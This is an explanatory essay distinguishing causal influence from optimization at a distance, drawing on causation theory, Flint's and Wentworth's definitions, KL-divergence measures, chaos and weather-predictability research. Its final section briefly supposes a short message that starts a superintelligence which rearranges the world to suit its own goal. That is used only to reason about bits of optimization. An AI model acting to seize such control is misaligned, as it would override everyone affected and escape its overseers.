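# Far-Reaching Causal Influence Versus Optimization at a Distance

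## What influence, steering and chaos mean

Optimization at a distance is a term from agent foundations, a small research field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. It means bringing some far-off part of the world into a chosen state through a long chain of intermediate causes. This is different from just having large effects on that part of the world, which is much more common. Suppose a man drops a lit match in a dry alley and half the town burns. A century later, the streets follow different lines, other families own the shops, and many of the people there would not exist if he hadn't dropped it. Now suppose he instead posts a letter asking a friend to meet him under the station clock at noon on Friday, and she does. The letter changed far less of the world than the match did, but it brought a particular person to a particular place, and changing a line in it would have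 brought her somewhere else. Nobody could have picked the town's later street plan by choosing how to drop a match.

Influence is easy to confuse with steering in systems that magnify small causes. If a nudge today can decide next month's weather, whether somebody clever enough could use nudges to choose that weather depends on how we define influence and steering, and on what happens to small differences over time.

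### Influence

Philosophers often define causal influence by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives David Lewis's 1973 version, in which event B depends causally on event A if B would occur if A did, and would not occur if A did not. The town's present street plan depends on the match in this way.

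Lewis came to think this test too coarse, and decades later, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), he considered what would have followed from a range of slightly different versions of a cause. If the results differ in whether, when or how the effect happens, the cause influences the effect. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the senior officer. Either order alone would have sent the soldiers forward, so a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish the two. But if the major had ordered them to take cover or retreat, they would have done so, whereas changing only the sergeant's order would have made no difference.

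Lewis set few limits on the pattern. Similar versions of the cause need not lead to similar versions of the effect, so a jumbled dependence, like the one between a match and a street plan, still counts. Nobody has to know the pattern, either. Lewis remarked that over any long stretch of history, claims about what would have happened become so speculative that we can know little about which event depends on which. In the plainest sense, then, an action has causal influence on a variable if the variable would have been different had the action been different, whether or not anyone could say how.

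Influence in this sense is very common. Lewis granted that a distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of a thrown rock, so almost everything before an event threatens to count among its causes. He answered that influence comes in degrees and that we may neglect tiny influences. That works for a rock thrown at a bottle, but in a system that amplifies small differences, tiny influences grow too large to neglect.

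A causal link can also be real but easily broken by a change in circumstances. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, compared two ways for Suzy to break a bottle. She can throw a rock at it, or she can scratch her nose after Billy has promised to throw a rock if she does. The breakage depends on her action either way. But her throw would still break the bottle at a different time or in a different wind, while scratching her nose works only if Billy is there and has made his promise. Woodward called the second kind of link sensitive. He didn't deny that such links are causal, but observed that people find them defective or at least peculiar. The match's effect on the town's history is also sensitive, since a shower of rain an hour earlier would have prevented it.

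### Optimizing systems and retargeting

Steering a variable requires more than influencing it. The steering must make the variable likely to end in a small range named in advance. The range has to be named in advance because one can describe any course of events afterward as aimed at the place where it ended. *Defining optimization*, a wiki entry from the research group Dovetail, lists this among the difficulties that a good formal definition must resolve. According to the same entry, agent foundations has no accepted definition of optimization yet.

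Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which later work in the field often cites, defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the optimizer and the object being optimized, and in some systems, such as a growing tree, the two can't be separated.

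A program that finds the square root of two passes Flint's test because it reaches a single target from a wide basin of starting values and recovers from interference. It starts from a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the first move takes x from 1 to 1.004. If someone uses a debugger to change x to 3 halfway through, the next move takes it to 2.916, and given time the program reaches the same final answer, 1.41421, to the last digit. Flint allowed any starting number, which is too broad, because a start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two and a start at 100 makes x swing ever more widely.

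Billiard balls rolling on a table are not an optimizing system. They eventually come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are rolling changes where they stop, and they do not tend toward any small set of arrangements. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system either. After a push, it stays in its new orbit. It does not tend to return to the old one, but it does not diverge wildly either, so a system can lack a target without being chaotic.

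Flint treated retargetability as a separate property. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target, which it then moves towards just as dependably. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is retargetable because altering a few memory registers makes it carry the vase to another spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition of an optimizing system, but no tiny change to the ball or the valley will make it settle elsewhere. Trees are in between, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all of its cells at once. Retargetability distinguishes the letter from a drainpipe, which also delivers its contents reliably to one place.

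A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, epidemics and runaway global warming count as optimizers. Flint himself had said his concept was very close to that of a system with attractors, and Dovetail's researchers accept that attractors count, classifying them as "boring optimization". The definition's breadth does little harm if one also checks for retargeting and considers how much the actor had to know. Together, these checks recover much of what the reviewer found missing.

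### Optimization at a distance

Flint's definition does not include distance, which is the central idea of *Optimization at a Distance* by John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022). He pictured the world as a causal graph, a network in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. A line drawn around part of the graph marks that part as the agent. Arrows leaving it are actions, and arrows entering it are observations. But one can also draw such a line around a rock and say that it optimizes its actions, because it "wants" to do whatever it does.

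Wentworth's remedy was to count only agents that optimize something far away, where "far" means that many layers of other variables lie in between. For someone planning a party, the layers might be snapshots of the world at each moment between the planning and the party. This definition also covers cases that look local. When a commenter, aysja, pointed out that bacteria follow chemicals right beside them, Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far from its present decision.

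Long chains of layers lose most of the information that enters them. Wentworth calls one result the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. It states that distant parts of a graph interact only through information that the layers in between conserve almost perfectly, which is typically a small summary of everything that happened. For example, air molecules bump against a person's hair all day, but this has almost no effect far away beyond what it adds to temperature and pressure. Wentworth therefore proposed defining an agent's actions as whatever part of its behaviour gets into the summary. Under this definition, it matters little whether the agent is the driver alone or the driver and the car together, because the summary that reaches distant parts of the graph is the same.

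In an idealized gas that obeys exact, reversible laws, every bump still affects where the molecules are a minute later, so its causal influence persists. The bump is "lost" in the sense that it becomes useless to anyone who knows the rest of the gas imperfectly. Such a person can still predict the total energy of gas in a sealed, insulated box, but soon has no idea where any molecule is.

Wentworth compares optimization at a distance to a phased array, in which many small antennas are controlled together so that their waves add up to one strong beam that travels far. Another commenter, tailcalled, objected that the analogy is one-way, whereas agents repeatedly act, see what happens and act again. Wentworth agreed that a combined transmitter and receiver would be the right model.

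He also dealt with an objection that he had once raised himself, when the researcher Adam Shimi first suggested the idea to him. Let A be an action, X the far-off variable, and u(X) the value that the agent places on each state of X. For every action one can work out the average value to expect:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that the agent sets its action to A, and E is an average over everything the agent does not know. The new function u′ ranks actions without reference to X. Any agent that optimizes something distant is therefore also optimizing its own actions, which seems to bring back the problem of the rock. Wentworth replied that the translation runs only one way, since an agent may optimize something nearby without optimizing anything far off. The formula shows why. If two actions lead to the same distribution of distant outcomes, every possible u gives them the same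 u′, so concern for X cannot explain a preference between them. Wentworth admitted that he had not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not.

The formula also shows how the match differs from the letter. Two ways of dropping the match may lead to two very different towns, so the influence is enormous. But averaged over the wind, the dryness of the timber and a hundred years of accidents, both ways give much the same distribution of possible towns, so the man has no reason to prefer either. With the letter, one of the versions he might write is far better than the rest.

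Distance alone does not make an optimizer, and Wentworth did not claim that it does. In the same exchange, aysja imagined a rock coupled to a human who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state. This gives the rock effects as far-reaching as one likes, which raises the question of whether the pair is an optimizer. Wentworth answered that he was only laying groundwork, and that one necessary condition his post "does not address is robustness of the optimization to changes in the environment". He added that a rock looks unlike an optimizer because it lacks this robustness. Flint's definition depends on robustness, so each account supplies a condition that the other lacks.

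### Bits of optimization

An optimizer narrows down the likely states, and each halving of their number counts as one bit of optimization. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of a box's 16 slots. Turning the box on its side and shaking it leaves the marble in one of the 4 slots along the bottom, again with equal chances. This halves the number of likely states twice, from 16 to 8 to 4, which is two bits of optimization.

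The general formula compares two probability distributions. Write q(x) for the reference distribution, the probability of each outcome without the optimizer, and p(x) for the probability with it. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them in base 2:

D = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

For the marble, each of the 4 lower slots contributes ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ 1/16), or half a bit, for a total of 2 bits. For the letter, suppose the friend had one chance in 1,024 of being under the clock at noon on Friday without it, and the letter raised this to nine in ten. If we count only whether she is there, the letter's total is about 8.5 bits.

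Suppose someone instead leaves the box flat and knocks it while the marble is still rattling about. The marble may well end in a different slot from the one it would have reached, so the knock has influenced the outcome. But if that person cannot tell which slot the knock will favour, each slot still has a one in sixteen chance, and the knock has supplied no bits.

The KL divergence depends heavily on the reference distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, takes this to be what one expects either from not acting or from some default action. The paper also reviews a related measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which uses the default probability of doing at least as well as one did. Under this measure, reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores two bits. A commenter replied that a taco is easy to get in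 Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out such defaults is more or less the entire problem. The KL divergence also becomes infinite if the reference distribution assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

The KL divergence also doesn't measure whether anybody wanted the result. A match that makes the burning of a town nearly certain scores many bits, and so would a rockfall that did the same, so the score is evidence of steering only when a target is named alongside it. A theorem also shows that the number of bits of optimization cannot increase between an optimizer and a distant variable.

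### Chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness and stays within bounds, but small differences between its starting states grow exponentially. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), two nearby states that start a distance d apart are roughly d × e^(λt) apart after a time t, until they are as far apart as the bounds allow. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference grows if λ is positive or shrinks if it is negative. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 also separates neighbouring numbers exponentially, but it is not chaotic because the numbers grow without limit. Chaotic motion instead stretches differences and then folds back on itself. An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into and then moves within. It may be a single point, a repeating loop, a combination of cycles that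 never exactly realign, or, in the chaotic case, an intricate set over which the system moves without repeating itself. Some chaotic systems, such as frictionless billiards, conserve their energy and have no attractor. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos, and the usual candidates all have counterexamples, but these features are enough to recognize it for most purposes.

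Steering a system to a chaotic attractor is different from steering it to a particular state on that attractor. The system reaches the attractor from a broad range of starting states and returns to it after being disturbed, so the attractor as a whole fits Flint's idea of a target set. But an observer's initial uncertainty about the system's state grows until a forecast is no better than the long-run averages, and the time this takes is the prediction horizon. Someone who pushes the system can be confident that the push will change its state beyond that horizon, but can't predict what the new state will be.

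### Five questions

Five questions follow from these terms, and one can put them to any small input with distant effects.

1. *Does the outcome depend on the input?* This is the test for causal influence. The match and the letter both pass it, and so does almost anything that happens inside a chaotic system, so a yes settles very little.

2. *Does the chosen input make a target named in advance likely?* The comparison is now between probabilities with and without the actor's choice. If the friend eats her lunch under the station clock every Friday, the letter achieved next to nothing, however punctual she was.

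3. *Could the actor have chosen another target?* Changing one line of the letter moves the meeting to the harbour. The man with the match could burn the town or spare it, and had no say in what people built afterwards. Where there are alternatives, it matters how many there are and whether the same method reaches them equally well.

4. *Does the result survive disturbances and different starting states?* When her train is cancelled the friend takes the bus. The letter does nothing about the cancelled train; she does the correcting, and it is worth finding out in each case which part of the system does it.

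5. *What must the actor know, and when?* In open-loop control the actor fixes every input beforehand, and so has to know in advance how the whole chain will run. In closed-loop control the actor watches the system and corrects it as it goes. That takes less foresight, but it takes fresh measurements that arrive while there is still time to use them. The letter-writer needed an address and a fair idea of his friend's habits. To get a particular street plan out of a match, he would have needed to know the wind in the alley, the contents of every cellar and the next hundred years of the town council, all before he let go.

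## The butterfly effect as influence without a target

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, reran a computer simulation of the weather and typed in .506 for a value that had been .506127 the first time. The new forecast was dramatically different, as Campbell (2025) recounts in National Geographic. The change of one part in four thousand had a causal influence on the simulated weather, but Lorenz could not tell from the result which digits would produce a particular outcome, such as rain.

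Over the next eleven years he made several claims that people now conflate under the name "butterfly effect". These claims have different consequences for anyone who hopes to steer such a system.

### What Lorenz claimed

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid warmed from below. The fluid turns over in one direction, in swings that slowly grow, and then reverses. The number of swings between reversals follows no repeating pattern. Lorenz proved that if a bounded system never settles into repetition, then, leaving aside behaviour that fades with time, its path is unstable, which means that states too alike to tell apart can end up very different.

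He also noticed that the height of each peak of one variable nearly determines the height of the next. He idealized this as a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below ½ and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Under that rule, a small error ε grows to 2ᵏε after k peaks. Lorenz concluded that nobody can forecast the sufficiently distant weather by any method without knowing the present exactly. He could not determine from his theory how distant that was, and wrote that it might be a few days or a few centuries.

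Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* quotes a 1963 lecture in which Lorenz repeated a colleague's joking remark that, if the theory were right, one flap of a seagull's wings would change the weather forever. A butterfly replaced the gull in the title of a talk Lorenz gave in December 1972.

In his talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether a butterfly's flap in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He began by pointing out that if one flap can help produce a tornado, so can the butterfly's other flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and everything people do. He added that if a flap can produce a tornado, it can equally well prevent one.

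Lorenz went on to propose that over the years such tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which weather events occur. The butterfly effect is influence without a target because the disturbances leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that at a certain time of year Texas has a tornado on one day in ten, and that a butterfly flaps its wings some months earlier. In some of the atmospheres that might have existed at the time of the flap, it causes a tornado on an afternoon that would have been quiet, and in about as many others it prevents one. The chance of a tornado on a given day is one in ten with or without the flap, so the flap contributes zero bits of optimization, even if it changes when many tornadoes occur.

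Lorenz was not sure that a flap could do even this much. He thought its influence might spread through turbulent air but not through calm air, and might not cross the equator, since the tropical atmosphere behaves almost like a different fluid. Nobody can check this by experiment, because once you disturb the atmosphere you can't see what it would have done otherwise, so the evidence has to come from running a simulation twice, with and without the disturbance.

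### A horizon that better instruments would not move

In ordinary chaos, better measurement always helps. If an error of size δ doubles every D days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, then the forecast lasts

T = D × log₂(Δ/δ)

In 1972 Lorenz estimated that errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days. If this were the only way errors grew, halving the error in the observations would extend the forecast by three days, and cutting it a thousandfold would add a month. Such improvements would be expensive, but there would be no limit to how far ahead we could forecast.

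*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that, in fluids where large eddies contain smaller ones, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random. According to the abstract, this happens within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Doering and Seregin, 2014) reviewed the history of the phrase and argued that Lorenz used it to mean this limit, not the sensitivity of a simple system like his 1963 model, in which a small enough error always allows a long enough forecast.

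The reason is that small things go wrong faster. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less, by Lorenz's 1972 estimate, and after a day or so they have produced errors in the large-scale pattern. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives an idealized calculation. Imagine perfect observations and a weather model that divides the air into boxes, treats each box as uniform, and forecasts well for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes removes the old source of error, but the newly visible eddies are smaller and their errors double twice as fast, so the gain is only 3½ days. Another halving gains 1¾ days. If one could go on forever the total would be

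7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Whether such a series has a finite sum depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. Lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), give the condition. Let k be the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller eddies, and E(k) the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. An error takes roughly

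τ(k) = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If E(k) falls off as k^(−p), then τ changes by a factor of 2^((p−3)/2) each time the eddies halve in size. At p = 3 that factor is 1, every halving buys the same extra time, and the horizon can recede without limit. Below 3 the terms shrink and their sum is finite.

Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, drew on aircraft measurements that put p near 5/3 for wavelengths under about 400 km and closer to 3 for longer ones. When p is 5/3, each term in the series is about 0.63 times the previous one, so the infinite series adds up to only 2.7 times its first term.

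When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, behave like this. Real air also has viscosity, which smooths out the smallest eddies, so the halving must eventually stop. The abstract of *The real butterfly effect* therefore claims only that simulations and operational forecasts support a finite horizon for disturbances much smaller than a weather system but much larger than the scale at which viscosity takes over. Even for these disturbances, the effect comes and goes, and forecasters can often tell from a set of slightly different forecasts whether the atmosphere is in a sensitive state.

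The two kinds of unpredictability pose different obstacles to someone who wants to choose the weather on a particular day next spring. Under ordinary chaos, they would need better instruments, perhaps enormously better ones. But if Lorenz's 1969 claim holds at every scale, however small, even the slightest error would make the task impossible.

### Thirty doublings

A rule even simpler than Lorenz's shows how the same push can be steering when one person makes it and only influence when another does. The rule takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part, and repeats. From 0.3 the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. From 0.301 it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816. The gap between the two doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of 2. With x in binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the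 digit that has just crossed the point, so digits that were once too small to matter eventually become the leading ones.

Let an actor add one push to x before the first step. The available pushes are j × 2⁻⁴⁰, where j is any whole number from 0 to 1,023. They are all smaller than 2⁻³⁰, which is less than a billionth. Thirty steps multiply the push by 2³⁰, so it shifts the final x by

2³⁰ × j × 2⁻⁴⁰ = j/1,024

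We can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 1,024 equal cells, numbered 0 to 1,023. Raising j by one moves the final x up by exactly one cell, wrapping from the top cell to the bottom, so the pushes together can reach every cell.

Suppose the actor knows the starting value exactly. She works through the thirty steps on paper and finds that without a push x would land in cell 700. She wants it in cell 200. That is 524 cells further on, going past 1,023 and round through 0, so she chooses j = 524, a push of about half a billionth, and x lands in cell 200. To count the bits we need a reference distribution. A push picked at random would give each cell a chance of 1 in 1,024, and she has put all the probability on one cell, so the score is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. ("No push" cannot serve as the reference, because it gives cell 200 no chance at all and would make the score infinite.)

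A second actor has the same 1,024 pushes but knows the starting value to only 30 binary digits. After thirty steps the rule has deleted every digit he knew, so as far as he can tell x is equally likely to be anywhere. Adding j/1,024 and dropping the whole part leaves it equally likely to be anywhere. Each cell therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance whichever push he picks, and his score is 0 bits.

His pushes have just as much influence as hers. From any given starting value, changing j from 3 to 524 moves the final x by 521 cells, whoever makes the change. The two actors differ in knowledge, and in this system one can count exactly how much control that knowledge gives. Someone who knows 35 digits can get x into a block of 32 neighbouring cells of her choice, which is 5 bits of control. Knowing 40 digits gives the full 10 bits, so the first actor did not need perfect knowledge. But each additional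 step of distance requires one more digit of knowledge and pushes twice as fine.

The first actor can aim at any of 1,024 targets equally well, so her method passes the retargeting test, but it fails the test of surviving disturbances. If a random disturbance of up to 2⁻²⁹, about two billionths, shifts x after the first step, twenty-nine further doublings spread that shift over the entire range and erase all ten of her bits. Her control is open-loop, so she cannot correct for the disturbance. Chaos makes steering depend on what the actor knows, but it does not rule steering out. Researchers have kept Lorenz's 1963 model on one side with small pushes and moved simulated hurricanes with chosen perturbations.

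### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In the doubling map, the second actor can predict only thirty steps ahead. For the weather, the usual limit is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. The paper also summarizes later estimates, which are similar. Cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would give useful forecasts for the middle latitudes out to about 15 days, and simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds put the limit of prediction at about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

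Vonich and Hakim then tried to exceed the limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input. They started it from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared the forecast with the actual weather. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the starting state slightly, and ran the forecast again. They did this first for two-day forecasts and then for steadily longer ones.

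The adjustments reduced forecast error for all 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. Ten days out, the average error fell by 86%, and the smallest reduction was 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, tuned on 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill was statistically detectable for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the errors forecasters normally make in estimating the current state of the atmosphere.

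Vonich and Hakim steered the weather inside GraphCast. They chose a target, the actual weather of the following weeks, and found a small change to the starting state that brought the model to it. Like the first actor, they had full access to the rule and the starting value. Steering further ahead also required more digits. With ordinary 32-bit numbers they stopped at 14 days, because longer periods required ever finer adjustments, for which they needed 64-bit numbers.

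Vonich and Hakim's result is much weaker evidence about the atmosphere. They acknowledge that their method finds a good starting state only after the weather has happened, and they leave open whether anyone could find one in time to use it. Lorenz said in 1972 that he would be refuted by a forecasting scheme that generally gives good results two weeks or more ahead, and hindcasts tuned on the weather they are meant to predict don't meet that test. Tuning on 14 days of data holds a forecast close to the real weather up to day 14, after which it carries on much as a fresh forecast from day 14 would. The tuned forecasts stayed better than the untuned ones until nearly day 30, but this need not show skill beyond the data.

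Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, to test whether the adjustments had corrected the states or only compensated for GraphCast's faults. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, so some of the correction was real. Pangu-Weather also received less of the adjusted data than GraphCast did, which may account for part of the gap. The test covered only the 14-day tuning, so the claim about day 30 still rests on a single model.

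It is also unclear whether a network like GraphCast has a butterfly effect at all. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, June 2026) compares six machine-learning models with a conventional physics-based one. Selz and Craig shrank a typical set of errors in the starting state to a thousandth of their size and measured how quickly the forecasts drifted apart. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors scramble the clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards on waves in the air, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. No machine-learning model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early error growth. In others, the fast growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on whether the program ran on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor.

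Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. The rapid early growth of small errors was missing, but at wavelengths of about 400 km only NeuralGCM-ENS provided a real test of this, because the other three models started with errors about as large as they could get at that scale.

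Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found a likely cause in the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained identical networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data had an effect very like it, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its version with one-hour steps has much more butterfly-like error growth and gives useful forecasts for 2 days.

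These findings can be explained in two ways. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the real atmosphere may be predictable for a month and GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect is not a defect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the networks learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting the errors that come with them. If so, a network can forecast well and still be a poor guide to how long the real atmosphere stays predictable. The second explanation fits the evidence better because it rests on experiments that changed only the training data, but it has not been shown for GraphCast itself.

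These limits don't affect every kind of forecast equally. *Living with the butterfly effect* defines a "forecast skill horizon" as the time after which a set of forecasts does no better than long-run statistics, and puts it beyond two weeks for averages over large areas and long periods. By 2013, ECMWF could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow eastward-moving pattern of tropical rain, about 27 days ahead, and sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. Averages stay predictable for longer than details, much as the total energy of a gas remains predictable after the positions of its molecules no longer are. Someone trying to influence next season's weather would therefore do better to look for a way to shift an average than to try to produce a particular storm.

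### Does a wingbeat cause anything?

The blog post *The other butterfly effect* argues that a butterfly's flap usually has no effect, even in a chaotic system like the weather, because such systems are sensitive only in particular ways and at particular times. A reader asked for evidence but received none.

In the doubling map, a push disappears only if it is an exact binary fraction, which a push chosen at random almost never is. A push of ½ vanishes after one step, because two numbers exactly ½ apart land on the same point. The 1,024 pushes also vanish, since after 40 steps each has grown into a whole number, which the rule drops. A push of a third of a billionth is not a binary fraction, so it never vanishes.

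Friction is a better reason for doubt. In a letter printed under Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng concluded that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction turns motion at so small a scale into heat. Palmer (2024) replied there that this is plausible but that nobody has a rigorous proof either way, and that recent work on turbulence suggests large flows may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules.

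Small differences can grow even under strong friction. In Lorenz's 1963 model, friction is so strong that a cloud of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its volume in one typical circuit, yet neighbouring paths still separate because the cloud lengthens in one direction while it flattens in another. The model has no small eddies, though, so we cannot use it to determine whether any of the disturbance from a real wingbeat remains to grow in this way.

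Another objection is that the flap changes the weather but isn't a cause in any useful sense. *Does butterfly affect?*, an online essay by a complexity researcher, argues that we should compare all the ways the world might have gone with the flap to all the ways it might have gone without it. Random disturbances arrive constantly from everywhere, and one more makes no visible difference to the overall spread of outcomes. In reply, a commenter compared the flap to one number in a long list whose sum is either odd or even. Changing any number from odd to even flips the result, so every number matters equally.

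The analogy also shows where the objection is right. If you control one number and know nothing about the rest, the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever you choose, so you have influence but zero bits of optimization. If you know all the others, you can choose whether the total is odd or even, which is one bit. The doubling map behaves the same way when random noise is added to x at every step. For any particular series of noise values, the actor's push still moves the final x by exactly j/1,024. Averaged over noise large enough to hide where x will land, the push makes no difference to the odds. The objection is therefore a good argument that butterflies do not steer hurricanes, but a poor argument that they do not influence them.

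Other forecast errors far outweigh any caused by a butterfly. In Durran and Gingrich's simplified model of turbulence, knowing nothing about the smallest eddies spoiled a forecast about as fast as an error at the largest scale equal to a few millionths of the energy there. No weather service measures the large scales that accurately. Selz and Craig, citing earlier work, estimate that errors in the starting state would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the growth of small-scale errors became the main problem.

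Even if we grant a real butterfly the first of the five questions, it therefore does badly on the other four. Nobody can name a tornado that a given flap makes more likely, so the flap has no target that could be changed. Any stray gust would undo the result. Before the first flap, someone who wanted to train butterflies to prevent tornadoes would need to know how the air was moving around the whole planet, down to eddies the size of a wing.

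### Histories too rigid or too fragile to steer

People who hope to improve the distant future face a similar problem, and some have argued that human history is about as sensitive to small changes as the weather. Their argument starts with conception, when one of roughly 100 million genetically distinct sperm fertilizes an egg. If the parents had waited a minute, they would very likely have had a different child. That child would have behaved a little differently and changed the timing of other people's days, including when they conceived their own children, so the differences would have spread to strangers as well as descendants. If Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning, perhaps nobody now alive would exist.

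A child conceived a day later would have the same parents and similar genes, but could still turn out very different, as siblings often do. About half the time, the child would also be of the opposite sex from the original, which could matter a good deal in a hereditary monarchy.

If all of history is this fragile, deliberate efforts to shape the long-run future fail because nobody can tell which way an action will push it. The reformer is then like the actor who knows only 30 digits. If history is rigid, with economic forces (say) settling the outcome, such efforts fail because no individual's actions can change it. Deliberate efforts can work only between these extremes, where the outcome depends on what people do and somebody can foresee how.

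Different parts of history probably lie at different points on this range. Physicists would presumably have arrived at relativity a little later without Einstein, but nobody would have written *The Brothers Karamazov* without Dostoyevsky. Although the novel depended on one man, nobody could have arranged for it to be written. A Russian in 1820 who wanted the book to exist could have done nothing useful to bring it about.

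People can also shift a trend predictably even when they can't predict the fragile details. Burning coal changes which days have storms in ways nobody can predict, but it also warms the climate, which scientists can predict. Similarly, a donation that protects children from malaria will change who is born a generation later. The donor has no idea whether those people will be better or worse than the ones who would otherwise have been born, so this effect gives her no reason either to donate or to hold back. But she can expect fewer children to die of malaria.

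## A short message that starts a large process

Some small inputs change the odds of what follows enormously, unlike a butterfly's flap, which doesn't change the odds of a tornado. In 2022 Wentworth wrote a second post, about how much optimization can reach a distant target. A commenter on that post imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server. The code starts a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which then rearranges every part of the world to suit its goal. The commenter suggested that the sender had still applied only a modest amount of optimization, because the chance of typing those lines by accident isn't very small.

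The message is small by most standards. If it has 200 characters, each chosen from 64 possible symbols, it holds 1,200 bits, and a random typist would produce it once in 2¹²⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 362 digits. An ordinary photograph takes up some 20 million bits on a disk, so 1,200 bits are too few to choose its dots, let alone the position of everything on Earth. The sender caused the whole transformation, but to work out how much of it she steered, we need the theorem Wentworth proved in the same post, that bits of optimization can only be lost over a distance.

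### Why distance cannot add bits

Let M₀ be the sender's output, M₁ the state of the world one step later, M₂ the state after two steps, and so on up to the target. As before, p is an event's probability with the optimizer at work, and q is its probability under the reference distribution. At M₀, p and q may differ in any way, because a sender who knows what she is doing types differently from one who doesn't.

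The proof assumes that everything from there on, including the server, the cables and the laws of physics, works the same way whoever typed the message. The chance that a given M₀ leads to a given M₁ is therefore the same under p as under q.

Now compare p and q on the pair (M₀, M₁). The probability of a pair is the probability of one member times the probability of the other given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the KL divergence of the pair also splits into two parts, and we can start from either member:

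D(M₀, M₁) = D(M₀) + D(M₁ given M₀)

D(M₀, M₁) = D(M₁) + D(M₀ given M₁)

The last term of the first line is zero, because p and q agree about what follows from a given M₀. Setting the two lines equal leaves

D(M₀) = D(M₁) + D(M₀ given M₁)

A KL divergence is never negative, so D(M₁) cannot be larger than D(M₀). The same argument applies from M₁ to M₂ and at every later step.

For example, suppose the sender's output is a single digit. In the reference case it would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she sets it to 1, which is one bit of optimization. If each relay flips the digit one time in ten, 0.53 bits remain after the first relay and 0.32 after the second.

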